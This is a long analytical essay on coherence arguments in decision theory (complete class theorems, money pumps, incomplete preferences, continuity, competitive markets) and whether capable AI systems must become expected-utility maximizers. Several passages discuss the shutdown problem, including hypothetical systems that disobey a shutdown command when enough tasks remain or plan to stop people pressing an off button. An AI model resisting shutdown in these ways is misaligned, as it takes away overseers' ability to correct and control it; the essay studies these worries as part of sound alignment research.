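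The assumption that matters most for the debate about AI is that a single number measures the gain from each action in each state. Demski suggests deriving these numbers from preferences by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state, and sketches ways to do without their axioms of independence and continuity. But he still assumes that the agent can rank all the options within a state. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the complete class theorem therefore presupposes completeness and cannot be an argument for it. Suppose accepting an offer means swapping Vera's umbrella for a ticket, and she has a preferential gap between the two. Then no single number describes what she gains in each state. Without such numbers, her policies can't be plotted as points on a graph, so no line can separate them from their improvements, and the proof produces no prior.

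Yudkowsky replied that an exploiter can take advantage of the gap in Vera's preferences. If she has no preference between the umbrella and the ticket, she should not object when someone swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a losing cycle. Avoiding such cycles would give her complete preferences, and Wald's theorem would then apply. He added that a rock also escapes the theorem, since it has no preferences, and he asked for an example of a powerful agent that is not dominated but does not act like an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley answered that the theorem does cover a rock, which can be treated as indifferent between all options. He also denied that a gap obliges an agent to accept every swap, because an agent can remember what it gave up and refuse the last trade in the cycle. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that gaps harm agents that can refuse trades, because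 Wald's theorem does not supply one.

Another reply needs no exploiter. Demski points out that the mathematics is about compromise between different rankings. If the states are replaced by people, it shows that a group decision maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities when no alternative would benefit one member without harming another. The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar result. One person's preferential gap can have the same structure. Suppose Vera has two utility functions, one that assigns more utility to the umbrella and one that assigns more to the ticket, and she prefers one option to another only when it has more utility on both. Each policy then has two average gains in each state, one for each function. The separating-hyperplane argument works as before, and any policy that is undominated on all these measures maximizes some weighted sum of them.

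This weakens Thornley's objection for agents whose gaps come from several complete rankings. An observer could describe Vera's policy in a given problem as that of an expected-utility maximizer, even though she still has the gap. But the weights depend on which policy she chooses, and her policy in the next problem might fit different weights.

### How much a fitted prior predicts

The same is true of priors over whether the ship docked and whether the stranger is informed. Suppose an observer sees Vera refuse both offers, at 0.4 and at 0.6, and assumes that she considers the two questions independent. Many combinations of beliefs would explain her policy.

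| Probability that the stranger is informed | Probabilities of A that make refusing optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.5 only |
| 0.5 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 1/7 to 6/7 |

Statisticians face the same problem when they try to recover a prior from an estimator, a rule for guessing an unknown quantity from data. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* distinguishes undominated estimators that are compatible with only one prior from those compatible with uncountably many.

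These differences matter when the terms change. Suppose the same stranger will now ask Vera either to buy at 0.3 or to sell at 0.7. If her credence in A is 0.5, accepting either offer gains her 0.2 − 0.5m on average, where m is the probability that he is informed. She will accept if m is 0.2 and refuse again if m is 0.5, and her earlier refusal is consistent with both values.

The theorem does support some predictions. Suppose the stranger makes offers about the same ship on two days, and his terms are worse on the second day, with purchases at 0.45 and sales at 0.55. Refusing on the first day and accepting on the second gains 0.05 if he tosses a coin each day and loses 0.45 if he is informed. The reverse policy gains 0.1 or loses 0.4, which is better by 0.05 in every state. An observer who knows that Vera avoids dominated policies can therefore rule out the first policy without knowing anything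 about her beliefs.

This prediction depends on treating the two days as one problem. Suppose Wim treats Elga's two offers as separate problems and has no reason to think that anyone is informed. On Monday he refuses to buy a ticket at 0.4, and on Tuesday he refuses to sell one at 0.6. Elga's argument showed that no single probability of A justifies both refusals, but neither refusal is dominated in its own problem. If a coin toss had determined which offer he received, and he had chosen a policy beforehand, refusing whichever offer he received would have been dominated. Whether Wim counts as an expected-utility maximizer therefore depends on how his decisions are divided into problems, and Wald's theorem takes that division as given.

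One could remove the boundary by treating an agent's whole life as a single problem with a single policy. An undominated policy would then fit one prior throughout. But an observer sees only the choices the agent actually makes, while most of the policy concerns offers the agent never receives. Many priors will fit everything the agent has done so far but imply different choices in the future.

Another way to get predictions across problems is to assume more about the agent. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) presents a theorem about agents that satisfy a stability condition in every scenario that can be constructed from a given set of outcomes. Any action must in principle be able to lead to any outcome, so an outcome can't include the action that produced it. "Vera refused and kept her umbrella" would not qualify, though "Vera has her umbrella"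 might. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care about where they end up and not how they got there.

A prior may fit an agent's behaviour without having played any part in producing it. In the comments on Demski's essay, jessicata compares the prior to the weights one can assign to two people after they have struck a bargain. In John Nash's method, the two choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. An observer can find weights for which that agreement also maximizes a weighted sum, but only after working out what the agreement is. Demski basically agreed with this criticism. *Should you go with your best guess?* also distinguishes a person's beliefs from a probability distribution that rationalizes their behaviour, and concludes that complete class theorems and Dutch books place only very weak constraints on belief. Vera might refuse every stranger because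 her mother told her to. A prior on which half of all strangers come straight from the harbour would describe that policy correctly, but it would not predict what Vera would do if her mother changed her mind.

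## Incomplete preferences and the policy of refusing bad trades

Suppose Vera quotes coherent two-sided prices on every ship in the harbour and updates them by conditionalization, so no bookie can make a Dutch book against her. She also owns an old umbrella. She would pay up to 0.3 euros for one like it but wouldn't sell hers for less than 0.7, although she knows exactly what condition it is in. Her credence in A is 0.5, so a ticket on A is worth 0.5 euros to her, and she has a preferential gap between the ticket and the umbrella. The Dutch book theorem does not rule out this gap, because it constrains only the probabilities that an agent gives to payouts of money or utility.

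An expected-utility maximizer also needs a single utility function, which has to come from its preferences. Thornley made this point in 2023 against writers who had cited Dutch books and other results as proof that every agent risks choosing dominated options unless it maximizes expected utility. He argued that no theorem proves this.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the theorem takes these probabilities as given. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. An agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

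- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X. If it does both, it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y for some p below 1, and it prefers Y to qX + (1 − q)Z for some q above 0.

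The theorem holds in both directions, so an agent with even one preferential gap does not fit the theory. The case for the other axioms also depends on completeness. A pump like Yudkowsky's taxi rides shows only that strict preferences should not run in a circle. Vera might prefer her umbrella to a raincoat and the raincoat to a hat, but have a gap between the umbrella and the hat. Her preferences would then violate transitivity without forming a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) argues for completeness first and then relies on it to argue for transitivity. If the argument for completeness fails, the later arguments need repair as well.

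### A pump for completeness and a policy that stops it

The pump has two steps, and Vera knows about both in advance:

1. The stranger offers her the ticket in exchange for her umbrella.
2. If she accepts, he offers to return the umbrella in exchange for the ticket and five cents.

She prefers the umbrella to the umbrella less five cents, and she has a gap between the ticket and each of these. A gap allows her either to keep what she has or to swap, since neither item is worse than the other. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with her own umbrella and five cents less, when she could have kept it for nothing. If she were indifferent between the umbrella and the ticket, she would prefer the ticket to the umbrella less five cents and would refuse the second offer.

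Gustafsson calls a pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. This pump is not forcing, because Vera can refuse either offer without acting against a preference. The stranger also can't rely on it, and may end up having only swapped a ticket for an old umbrella.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option if the agent has already turned down one it prefers. Once Vera has given up the umbrella, she will not accept the umbrella minus five cents, so she keeps the ticket. He argues that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

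To see why, suppose Vera turned down W earlier and must now choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than W. The policy would make her act against a preference only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than W, by transitivity, and Vera would have taken W because she would have foreseen that both later options were worse. If she did not know that the second offer was coming, she might still lose five cents, but Thornley would blame her lack of information, not her preferences.

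Yudkowsky thought an exploiter could still use such gaps to complete a losing cycle. Another critic of Thornley tried this on an agent like Vera with her umbrella, raincoat and hat. She first chooses between the umbrella and the hat. If she takes the hat, she will pay a cent to exchange it for the raincoat and another cent to exchange that for the umbrella, so she ends up with the umbrella less two cents. Thornley answered that if she knows the sequence, she will see where choosing the hat leads and take the umbrella at the start. In this small market, Vera is neither dominated nor an expected-utility maximizer. She meets the formal part of Yudkowsky's challenge to name a powerful agent of this kind, but she is hardly powerful. Thornley also conceded that an agent with a single gap may behave almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer, but an agent can have any number of gaps.

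### Choosing among sequences of trades

The AI researcher John Wentworth once proposed a simpler rule that also stops the money pump. Under this rule, an agent with gaps in its preferences accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get. Vera would then refuse to trade the umbrella for the ticket, because she doesn't strictly prefer the ticket. But if the stranger's second offer were the umbrella plus five cents in exchange for the ticket, refusing the first trade would make her miss a free five cents. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, start their argument against incomplete preferences from this weakness.

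Thornley replied with a broader policy, the Caprice Rule, for an agent whose preference gaps come from having several utility functions. Vera has such a gap if one function assigns the umbrella 0.3 and another assigns it 0.7, while both assign the ticket 0.5. The rule forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to an outcome that scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

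Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a related rule and proves results about it. At each point, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it. From the rest, it chooses a plan that is not worse than any that was open earlier. Earlier plans are used only to break ties, so the rule never requires the agent to choose a plan it likes less than another it could still choose.

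| Rule | What Vera may end up with if the umbrella comes back less five cents | What she may end up with if it comes back plus five cents |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only strict improvements | The umbrella | The umbrella |
| Never choose anything worse than an option already turned down | The umbrella or the ticket | The umbrella, the ticket, or the umbrella plus five cents |
| Caprice Rule | The umbrella or the ticket | The ticket, or the umbrella plus five cents |
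| Petersen's rule | The umbrella or the ticket | The ticket, or the umbrella plus five cents |

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. He proves that his rule makes agents opportunistic when they know all the trades in advance. The result extends to uncertain trades if the agent reasons backwards from its last choice. If the agent instead picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen does not assume that preferences are transitive, only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

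### Whether a past refusal should count

Gustafsson thinks these rules are mistaken because they let an option that is no longer available affect what Vera does next. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent still has, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. After the first swap, Vera can no longer keep the umbrella for free. That loss is a sunk cost, and she has no more reason to take the ticket than to take the umbrella less five cents.

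Gustafsson locates the error in the first swap. It could not lead to anything Vera prefers to the umbrella, and it could lead to something worse, so a cautious agent would refuse it. But he then builds a pump that exploits caution. Vera starts with the umbrella and knows that the following offers are coming:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the umbrella, pays five cents, and trading ends | She gets offer 2 |
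| 2 | She keeps the umbrella, pays ten cents, and trading ends | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the umbrella for the ticket, and trading ends | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She swaps the umbrella and five cents for the ticket | She keeps the umbrella |

A cautious agent that looks only at what lies ahead reasons backwards:

- At offer 4 she has a gap, so she might do either.
- Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave her with the ticket less five cents. That is worse than the ticket, and refusing can't lead to anything she prefers to the ticket, so she would accept.
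- At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the umbrella less ten cents and the ticket. She has a gap here too, so she might do either.
- Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave her with the umbrella less ten cents, and it can't lead to anything she prefers to the umbrella less five cents. She pays the five cents.

She could have kept the umbrella without losing any money by refusing all four offers, but this time her caution and her preferences together require the loss. Under Thornley's policy she can safely refuse them all, because after turning down the umbrella minus five cents she will not accept the umbrella minus ten cents, and after turning down the ticket she will not pay extra for it later.

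So the central disagreement is about separability. Gustafsson asks why a choice Vera can no longer change should matter to her now, and he thinks the problems with sticking to a plan become clear once its defenders spell the idea out. Thornley can answer that the past settles only choices that her preferences leave open. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, so he considers it irrelevant whether anyone will ever meet his four offers. A forecast about AI needs a different premise, that a capable system will not use its memory of past offers to break ties, and his argument does not show that designers can't build a system that does.

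### Pumps that foresight cannot stop

Agents with circular preferences can also try to avoid exploitation by looking ahead and refusing trades. In Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. If a seller announces that he will take her through these trades and back to vanilla for a fee, she can refuse the first trade and keep her vanilla and her money.

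That defence works only if refusing preserves what she has. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz considers a seller who repeats any offer that Jones refuses, making at most three offers in total. If she reasons backwards from the last offer, she accepts every trade. Dougherty objects that this reasoning requires her to trust that she will choose rationally later, even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the objection with a sequence in which every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading.

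Dougherty's own money pump does not rely on backward reasoning. Jones starts with a pint each of vanilla, chocolate and strawberry, and the seller offers her three separate trades. She can give up vanilla and a small fee for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. Suppose she expects to accept the last two. If she also accepts the first, she ends up with one pint of each flavour and less money. If she refuses it, she ends up with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and no strawberry, and pays nothing. She prefers to accept, because she would rather have strawberry than vanilla and the fee. By the same comparison, she prefers to accept each trade whatever she does about the other two, so she has no reason to refuse any of them, even if she foresees the loss.

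The argument assumes that her ranking of the flavours does not depend on how much ice cream she has, and that accepting one trade does not influence whether she accepts the others. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument doesn't apply to Vera. Suppose she owns an umbrella and a ticket, and the stranger offers to swap her umbrella for a second ticket and, separately, to give her an umbrella in exchange for a ticket and five cents. Dougherty's reasoning requires her to strictly prefer making each trade, but she has a preferential gap in both cases. She can refuse either trade, and if she has accepted the first, Thornley's policy requires her to refuse the second. Accepting one trade then influences whether she accepts the other, which Dougherty's second assumption rules out.

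### Gaining by completing preferences

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps can do better by its own standards if it fills them. Their example is a pair of friends, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it only if both agree. They assign these utilities to three of the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

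John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they rank anchovy neither above nor below either one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The vetoes block both swaps, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, they make both swaps. They still get anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

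If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes up three-quarters of the time, the same contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a random draw at the signing. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one-third. Anchovy still turns up three-quarters of the time, and both averages rise by 0.25. They conclude that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, it has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences. If so, only preferences that a utility function can represent would be stable.

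Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the friends sign the contract because they think ahead, but don't think ahead when they trade. That combination makes sense if a designer or a training process fixes the preferences of a system that does not plan. The friends must also agree on how likely each offer is.

Thornley answered that the argument works only against agents that accept nothing but strict improvements. If an agent can see the later offer, the Caprice Rule already secures the gain. If it can't, it never learns that it missed anything and has no reason to change. Nor would completing its preferences always help. Suppose Vera cannot see ahead and must choose between the umbrella and the ticket. There is an even chance that choosing the ticket would lead to an offer of the umbrella plus five cents. Otherwise, choosing the umbrella would lead to an offer of the ticket plus five cents.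 If she chooses the umbrella with probability p, the probability that she misses the better offer is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so a fixed preference for either item would not protect her.

Wentworth replied that real agents may not know which trades they will be offered, even if they think ahead, and that this problem is easy to miss in small decision trees. Thornley would treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. If there is a 50% chance of a later offer, and Vera would accept it with probability p, then swapping now gives her the umbrella plus five cents with probability 0.5p and the ticket otherwise. She can compare that lottery with the umbrella and refuse the swap if the lottery is worse.

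In the pizza example, this reply works only if the friends decide before they see an offer. Refusing both swaps is worse for each of them than accepting both, so a rule that compares whole plans forbids refusing both. But once an offer arrives, one friend gains from the swap and the other loses, so neither accepting nor refusing is dominated. An agent that compares plans in advance gets the benefit of Wentworth and Lorell's contract by committing itself much as the contract would.

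### Whether the policy completes preferences anyway

Wentworth suspected that such a policy gradually fills the gaps in an agent's preferences. After Vera swaps the umbrella for the ticket, she always refuses the umbrella less five cents, as if she preferred the ticket. Thornley agreed that her choices move towards completeness, but they would become complete only after she had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

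Petersen calls this worry "trammelling". He argues that if Vera knew the possible trades from the start, a later refusal only carries out a plan that she chose freely from several acceptable ones. He compares her to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, even though it never preferred the hay to the water.

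Trades that the agent had never considered are harder for him to handle, because they can make the agent favour one side of a gap in its preferences. He proves that this effect is limited in cases without chance events. Suppose an agent's options fall into groups, and it can rank any two options within a group but none across groups. However many new offers arrive, each group will still contain at least one option that the agent is free to choose. Vera, for example, could still choose either the best umbrella deal or the best ticket deal.

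Wentworth objects that Petersen has only moved the completion of the agent's preferences to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan and then acts as if its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does useful work. A system with gaps between being shut down earlier and later should have no reason to give anything up to get either. But Wentworth fears that it might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button and then stop people from pressing it.

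Petersen replied that a single choice does not reveal a preference, because the system might choose differently if given the same options again. He accepted that his rule alone would not make a system safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions on how the system chooses, and Petersen had not yet worked out how a system that met all of them would behave. His theorems are therefore a better reply to the charge that preference gaps lead to dominated choices than to Wentworth's worry about the shutdown button.

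### Continuity and the design of AI systems

Bales found that no one has produced an exploitation argument for continuity. Suppose Vera prefers either a euro or 0.99 euros to nothing, but would not accept any risk of going blind, however small, to get a euro. If she holds a gamble that pays a euro but carries some risk of blindness, she will therefore exchange it for 0.99 euros for certain. She gives up one cent whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because Vera gets something for her cent and may have avoided going blind.

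Bales doubts that AI systems will also avoid quasi-exploitation, since a system that gave infinite weight to some outcome might willingly pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. He suggests either dropping continuity or keeping it as a simplifying assumption. He is less sympathetic to Thornley on completeness. He suspects that the exploitation argument for it succeeds when the aim is only to model how AI systems behave, though he does not develop the point.

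Some researchers want AI systems to represent incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a game in which a robot tries to serve a person whose utilities it must learn from her choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she can switch it off. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of what she wants, deferring adds only the risk of her mistakes, so it never defers.

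A person with gaps in her preferences can seem to be making mistakes. Developers often align language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. If Vera must choose between the umbrella and the ticket, she may give more weight to one of her utility functions on Monday and to the other on Tuesday, and so reverse her choice. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can report that the options are incomparable, and otherwise chooses without error, deferring to her is never dominated. However, the gaps in this game belong to the person, so the proof gives designers a reason to record them but does not show that a capable system would keep gaps of its own.

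Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by giving up continuity, and they can keep completeness. Suppose a system gets a bonus of 25 for obeying a shutdown command and 10 for each task it finishes by disobeying. It obeys if two tasks remain but not if three do. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite one would make the differences between tasks irrelevant. They therefore rank options first by whether the system obeys and use the value of the tasks only to break ties, so no amount of work can outweigh a shutdown command.

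The ranking causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Driving a car always risks killing someone, so a system that ranked "do not kill" first might refuse to drive at all, much as Vera pays her cent to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. Benavoli and colleagues think that a shutdown command avoids most of this problem, because its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for what follows, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

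## Whether pressure to avoid exploitation produces a goal-directed maximizer

Even if every departure from expected utility theory exposed an agent to some losing series of trades, capable AI systems would follow the theory only if something removed those departures. The argument relies on developers, competition and the AI systems themselves to remove them.

Bales accepts that there is some pressure to avoid exploitation but doubts that it removes every weakness. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular, even though each director's may be consistent. Boards presumably keep voting because circular preferences rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits. Intelligence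 may even make consistency harder. Many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people violate, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences that can conflict. Bales treats both points as only suggestive.

### Grace's force towards consistency

Grace explains how the pressure could work without anyone thinking about the theorems. An inconsistent agent may have a reason to reform itself, its makers may have a reason to reform it, or it may lose out to more consistent rivals.

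In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the $5 one. If the program prefers that its user have more money but weighs money differently in each comparison, its own preferences give it a reason to change, even though an observer could instead explain its choices by supposing that it likes agreeing to things. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off eventually.

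Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this force is, and people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also leaves open whether an inconsistent agent should want to reform by its own standards, and Bales gives a reason to doubt that it should. Suppose Vera prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and she trains an assistant with consistent preferences to order for her. The assistant has to lack one of her preferences. If it ranks onion first and mushroom last, it will pay a cent to replace a mushroom pizza with an onion one. Vera prefers mushroom to onion, so by her standards the assistant is paying for a worse pizza.

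### Cheaper ways to stop losing

An agent loses nothing from a weakness that nobody exploits, so it is under little pressure to change. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the right offers. Bales notes that ordinary events could also lead an agent through a cycle of choices that leaves it worse off, but that would give it a reason to fix only the cycles it is likely to encounter.

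Consistent preferences also don't prevent most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters give false information, investors profit from knowing more, and states threaten force. Suppose Vera trades one-euro bets with 100 customers at a single price of 0.5, and 20 of them know whether the ship they are betting on has docked. She loses 10 euros on average. If one customer also knows about her circular pizza preferences and leads her through the three swaps once, at a cent each, she loses another three cents. With limited time to improve Vera, it would be better to teach her to quote a spread than to make her preferences consistent. Bales counts such forgone improvements as an opportunity cost of consistency. Another drawback is the computation required, because maximizing expected utility exactly is intractable when an agent distinguishes very many possible states of the world,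 though approximations may be feasible.

If Vera meets exploiters, she can limit her losses without making her preferences consistent. Suppose she starts with a mushroom pizza and a stranger keeps offering to swap her pizza for one with a topping she prefers.

| Vera's rule | What she pays the stranger | What the rule may cost her elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every swap she prefers | Three cents a round, for as long as he keeps offering | Nothing |
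| Spend at most five cents on swaps | Five cents | Good swaps after the money has run out |
| Never take back a topping she has given up | Two cents | A swap back when her tastes have changed |
| Refuse all swaps | Nothing | Every good swap |

Under the rule against taking toppings back, Vera ends up with onion if she starts with mushroom, with mushroom if she starts with pineapple, and with pineapple if she starts with onion. No single ranking of the toppings explains all three results, yet no stranger can take more than two cents from her. The rule also weakens the pressure on her to make her preferences consistent, because doing so would now save her at most two cents per stranger.

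An agent that refuses every offer misses out on any gains from trade, and one that meets many kinds of exploiter may need a long list of special rules. At some point, consistent preferences could be a simpler way to avoid exploitation. Bales therefore proposes a weaker premise, that pressure to avoid exploitation moves AI systems towards approximating agents that nobody can exploit, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that a system will satisfy the axioms in situations it seldom meets.

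### Markets that protect inconsistent agents

Competition between would-be exploiters can also prevent the loss. In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), the economist Laibson imagines someone who believes eating an apple will save their life and so values an apple at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they believe only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them much more.

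Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand, makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. This holds even if their preferences change over time and they are wrong about how they will behave later.

Laibson illustrates the theorem with a consumer who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. The consumer's utility today is

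ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts consumed on the three days. Tomorrow it will be ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. Today the consumer gives the last two days equal weight and wants to even them out. Tomorrow the consumer will favour that day over the last one, but doesn't foresee this.

| | One trader makes every offer | Many traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
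| After trading on the first day | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on the second day | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader charges for both changes of plan and leaves the consumer with less on every day, a total loss of about 0.33 units. When traders compete, they exchange one day's consumption for another's one for one. Total consumption stays at 6 units, so the consumer can't end up with less on every day.

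Laibson notes that economists have used money pumps to argue that people with unusual preferences will go bankrupt and stop mattering, or that these preferences must be rare because such losses are rare. Laibson and Yariv conclude that the absence of Dutch books does not by itself distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones. Likewise, an AI system that never loses money to a pump may have consistent preferences, or it may just deal with traders who undercut one another.

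The theorem assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning roughly that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on what the consumer has on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives an alternative condition and cites a proof that a competitive equilibrium may not exist when preferences over time are intransitive. The theorem therefore offers no general protection to an agent with circular preferences. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) also assumes that trading is free. If it isn't, Dutch books become plausible, but only for agents that mispredict their own behaviour.

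Competitive markets don't prevent every bad result either. If the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days, competitive trading again ends at 3, 2 and 1. This is worse than not trading, by the preferences the consumer has on each day. It isn't a Dutch book, because the consumer has more on the first day. Competition also doesn't stop informed traders from profiting at other people's expense, as Glosten and Milgrom's model shows.

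Pressure for consistency should therefore be strongest where an agent depends on one powerful counterparty. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain an AI system's code. Such an adversary could test offers on a copy until one works. But even against a single trader, Laibson's consumer does not need consistent preferences. A consumer who foresees their own change of mind ends with 3, 2 and 1, and the trader gains nothing. In this case, pressure to avoid exploitation rewards accurate self-prediction, and the consumer's preferences can keep changing from day to day.

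### A utility function for any behaviour

Even if this pressure does turn an AI system into an expected-utility maximizer, Bales argues that we can't predict anything about what the system will do from that fact alone. For example, someone may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. They might then pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back, which would make their preferences seem circular when they aren't.

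The utility function that fits the twitching creature is one case of a general construction that Rohin Shah gave in 2018. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A machine that refuses every trade maximizes a utility function that gives one point for each refusal. Over 100 offers, it scores 100. If it accepted one, even a free euro, it would score 99. The money it turns down doesn't count as a loss under this function.

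The construction needs an adjustment if the machine's actions affect how many decisions it will face. Suppose the machine doesn't resist when someone switches it off after ten offers. Under the original function, resisting would lose it one point but earn it another for each offer it could refuse later. To fit a machine that doesn't resist, the function has to give zero for everything after the first departure from what the machine actually does. Without that adjustment, the function describes a machine that behaves the same way until someone tries to switch it off, but then has a reason to resist so that it can keep refusing offers.

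Shah also points out that most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern lotteries. If an AI system could predict everything perfectly, the axioms would require little more than transitive choices. He finds it implausible that transitivity alone could show that AI is dangerous, yet perfect prediction should not make AI any safer.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agrees with Shah and examines what preferences are about. The axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single time, whereas the prediction about AI concerns behaviour over time. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, then every series of actions is the best one under some preferences. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, a traveller who pays to go in a circle looks inconsistent. But this definition also excludes reasonable goals, such as writing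 a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, because success can't be judged from the state of the world at any one moment.

Even the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and remember the trip. An observer who calls the trip circular has to decide that these differences don't matter, and no theorem determines which differences to ignore. Ngo later lost confidence that these two definitions are useful but stood by the main argument.

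Vera's rule against taking toppings back raises the same difficulty. If an outcome includes only the pizza in front of her, no utility function fits her choices. If it also includes her earlier swaps, some utility function fits her choices, but one would fit any choices she could have made.

### Utilities over resources and results

An obvious reply is that nobody will build a useful agent that cares about exact histories. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky argues from an example about resources. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with. If apples have any value to her, she would have done better not to trade. A training process that scored a system on its final stock of fruit would penalize such trades.

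One way to make this reply precise is to treat two histories as the same outcome unless the developers care about the difference or the training process responds to it. If the only relevant difference is final wealth, a utility function can't assign value to refusing a bet for its own sake. Turning down a free euro is then a dominated choice, so the claim that a system maximizes expected utility rules out some behavior.

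But the prediction now depends on facts about developers and training that no theorem establishes. A bank might reward a trading program for profit only when the compliance department has approved its trades. The program's utility function would then depend on how it made the money as well as how much. We would also need evidence that the trained system aims at the results that earned it reward. It may only have acquired habits that produced those results in training but may not elsewhere.

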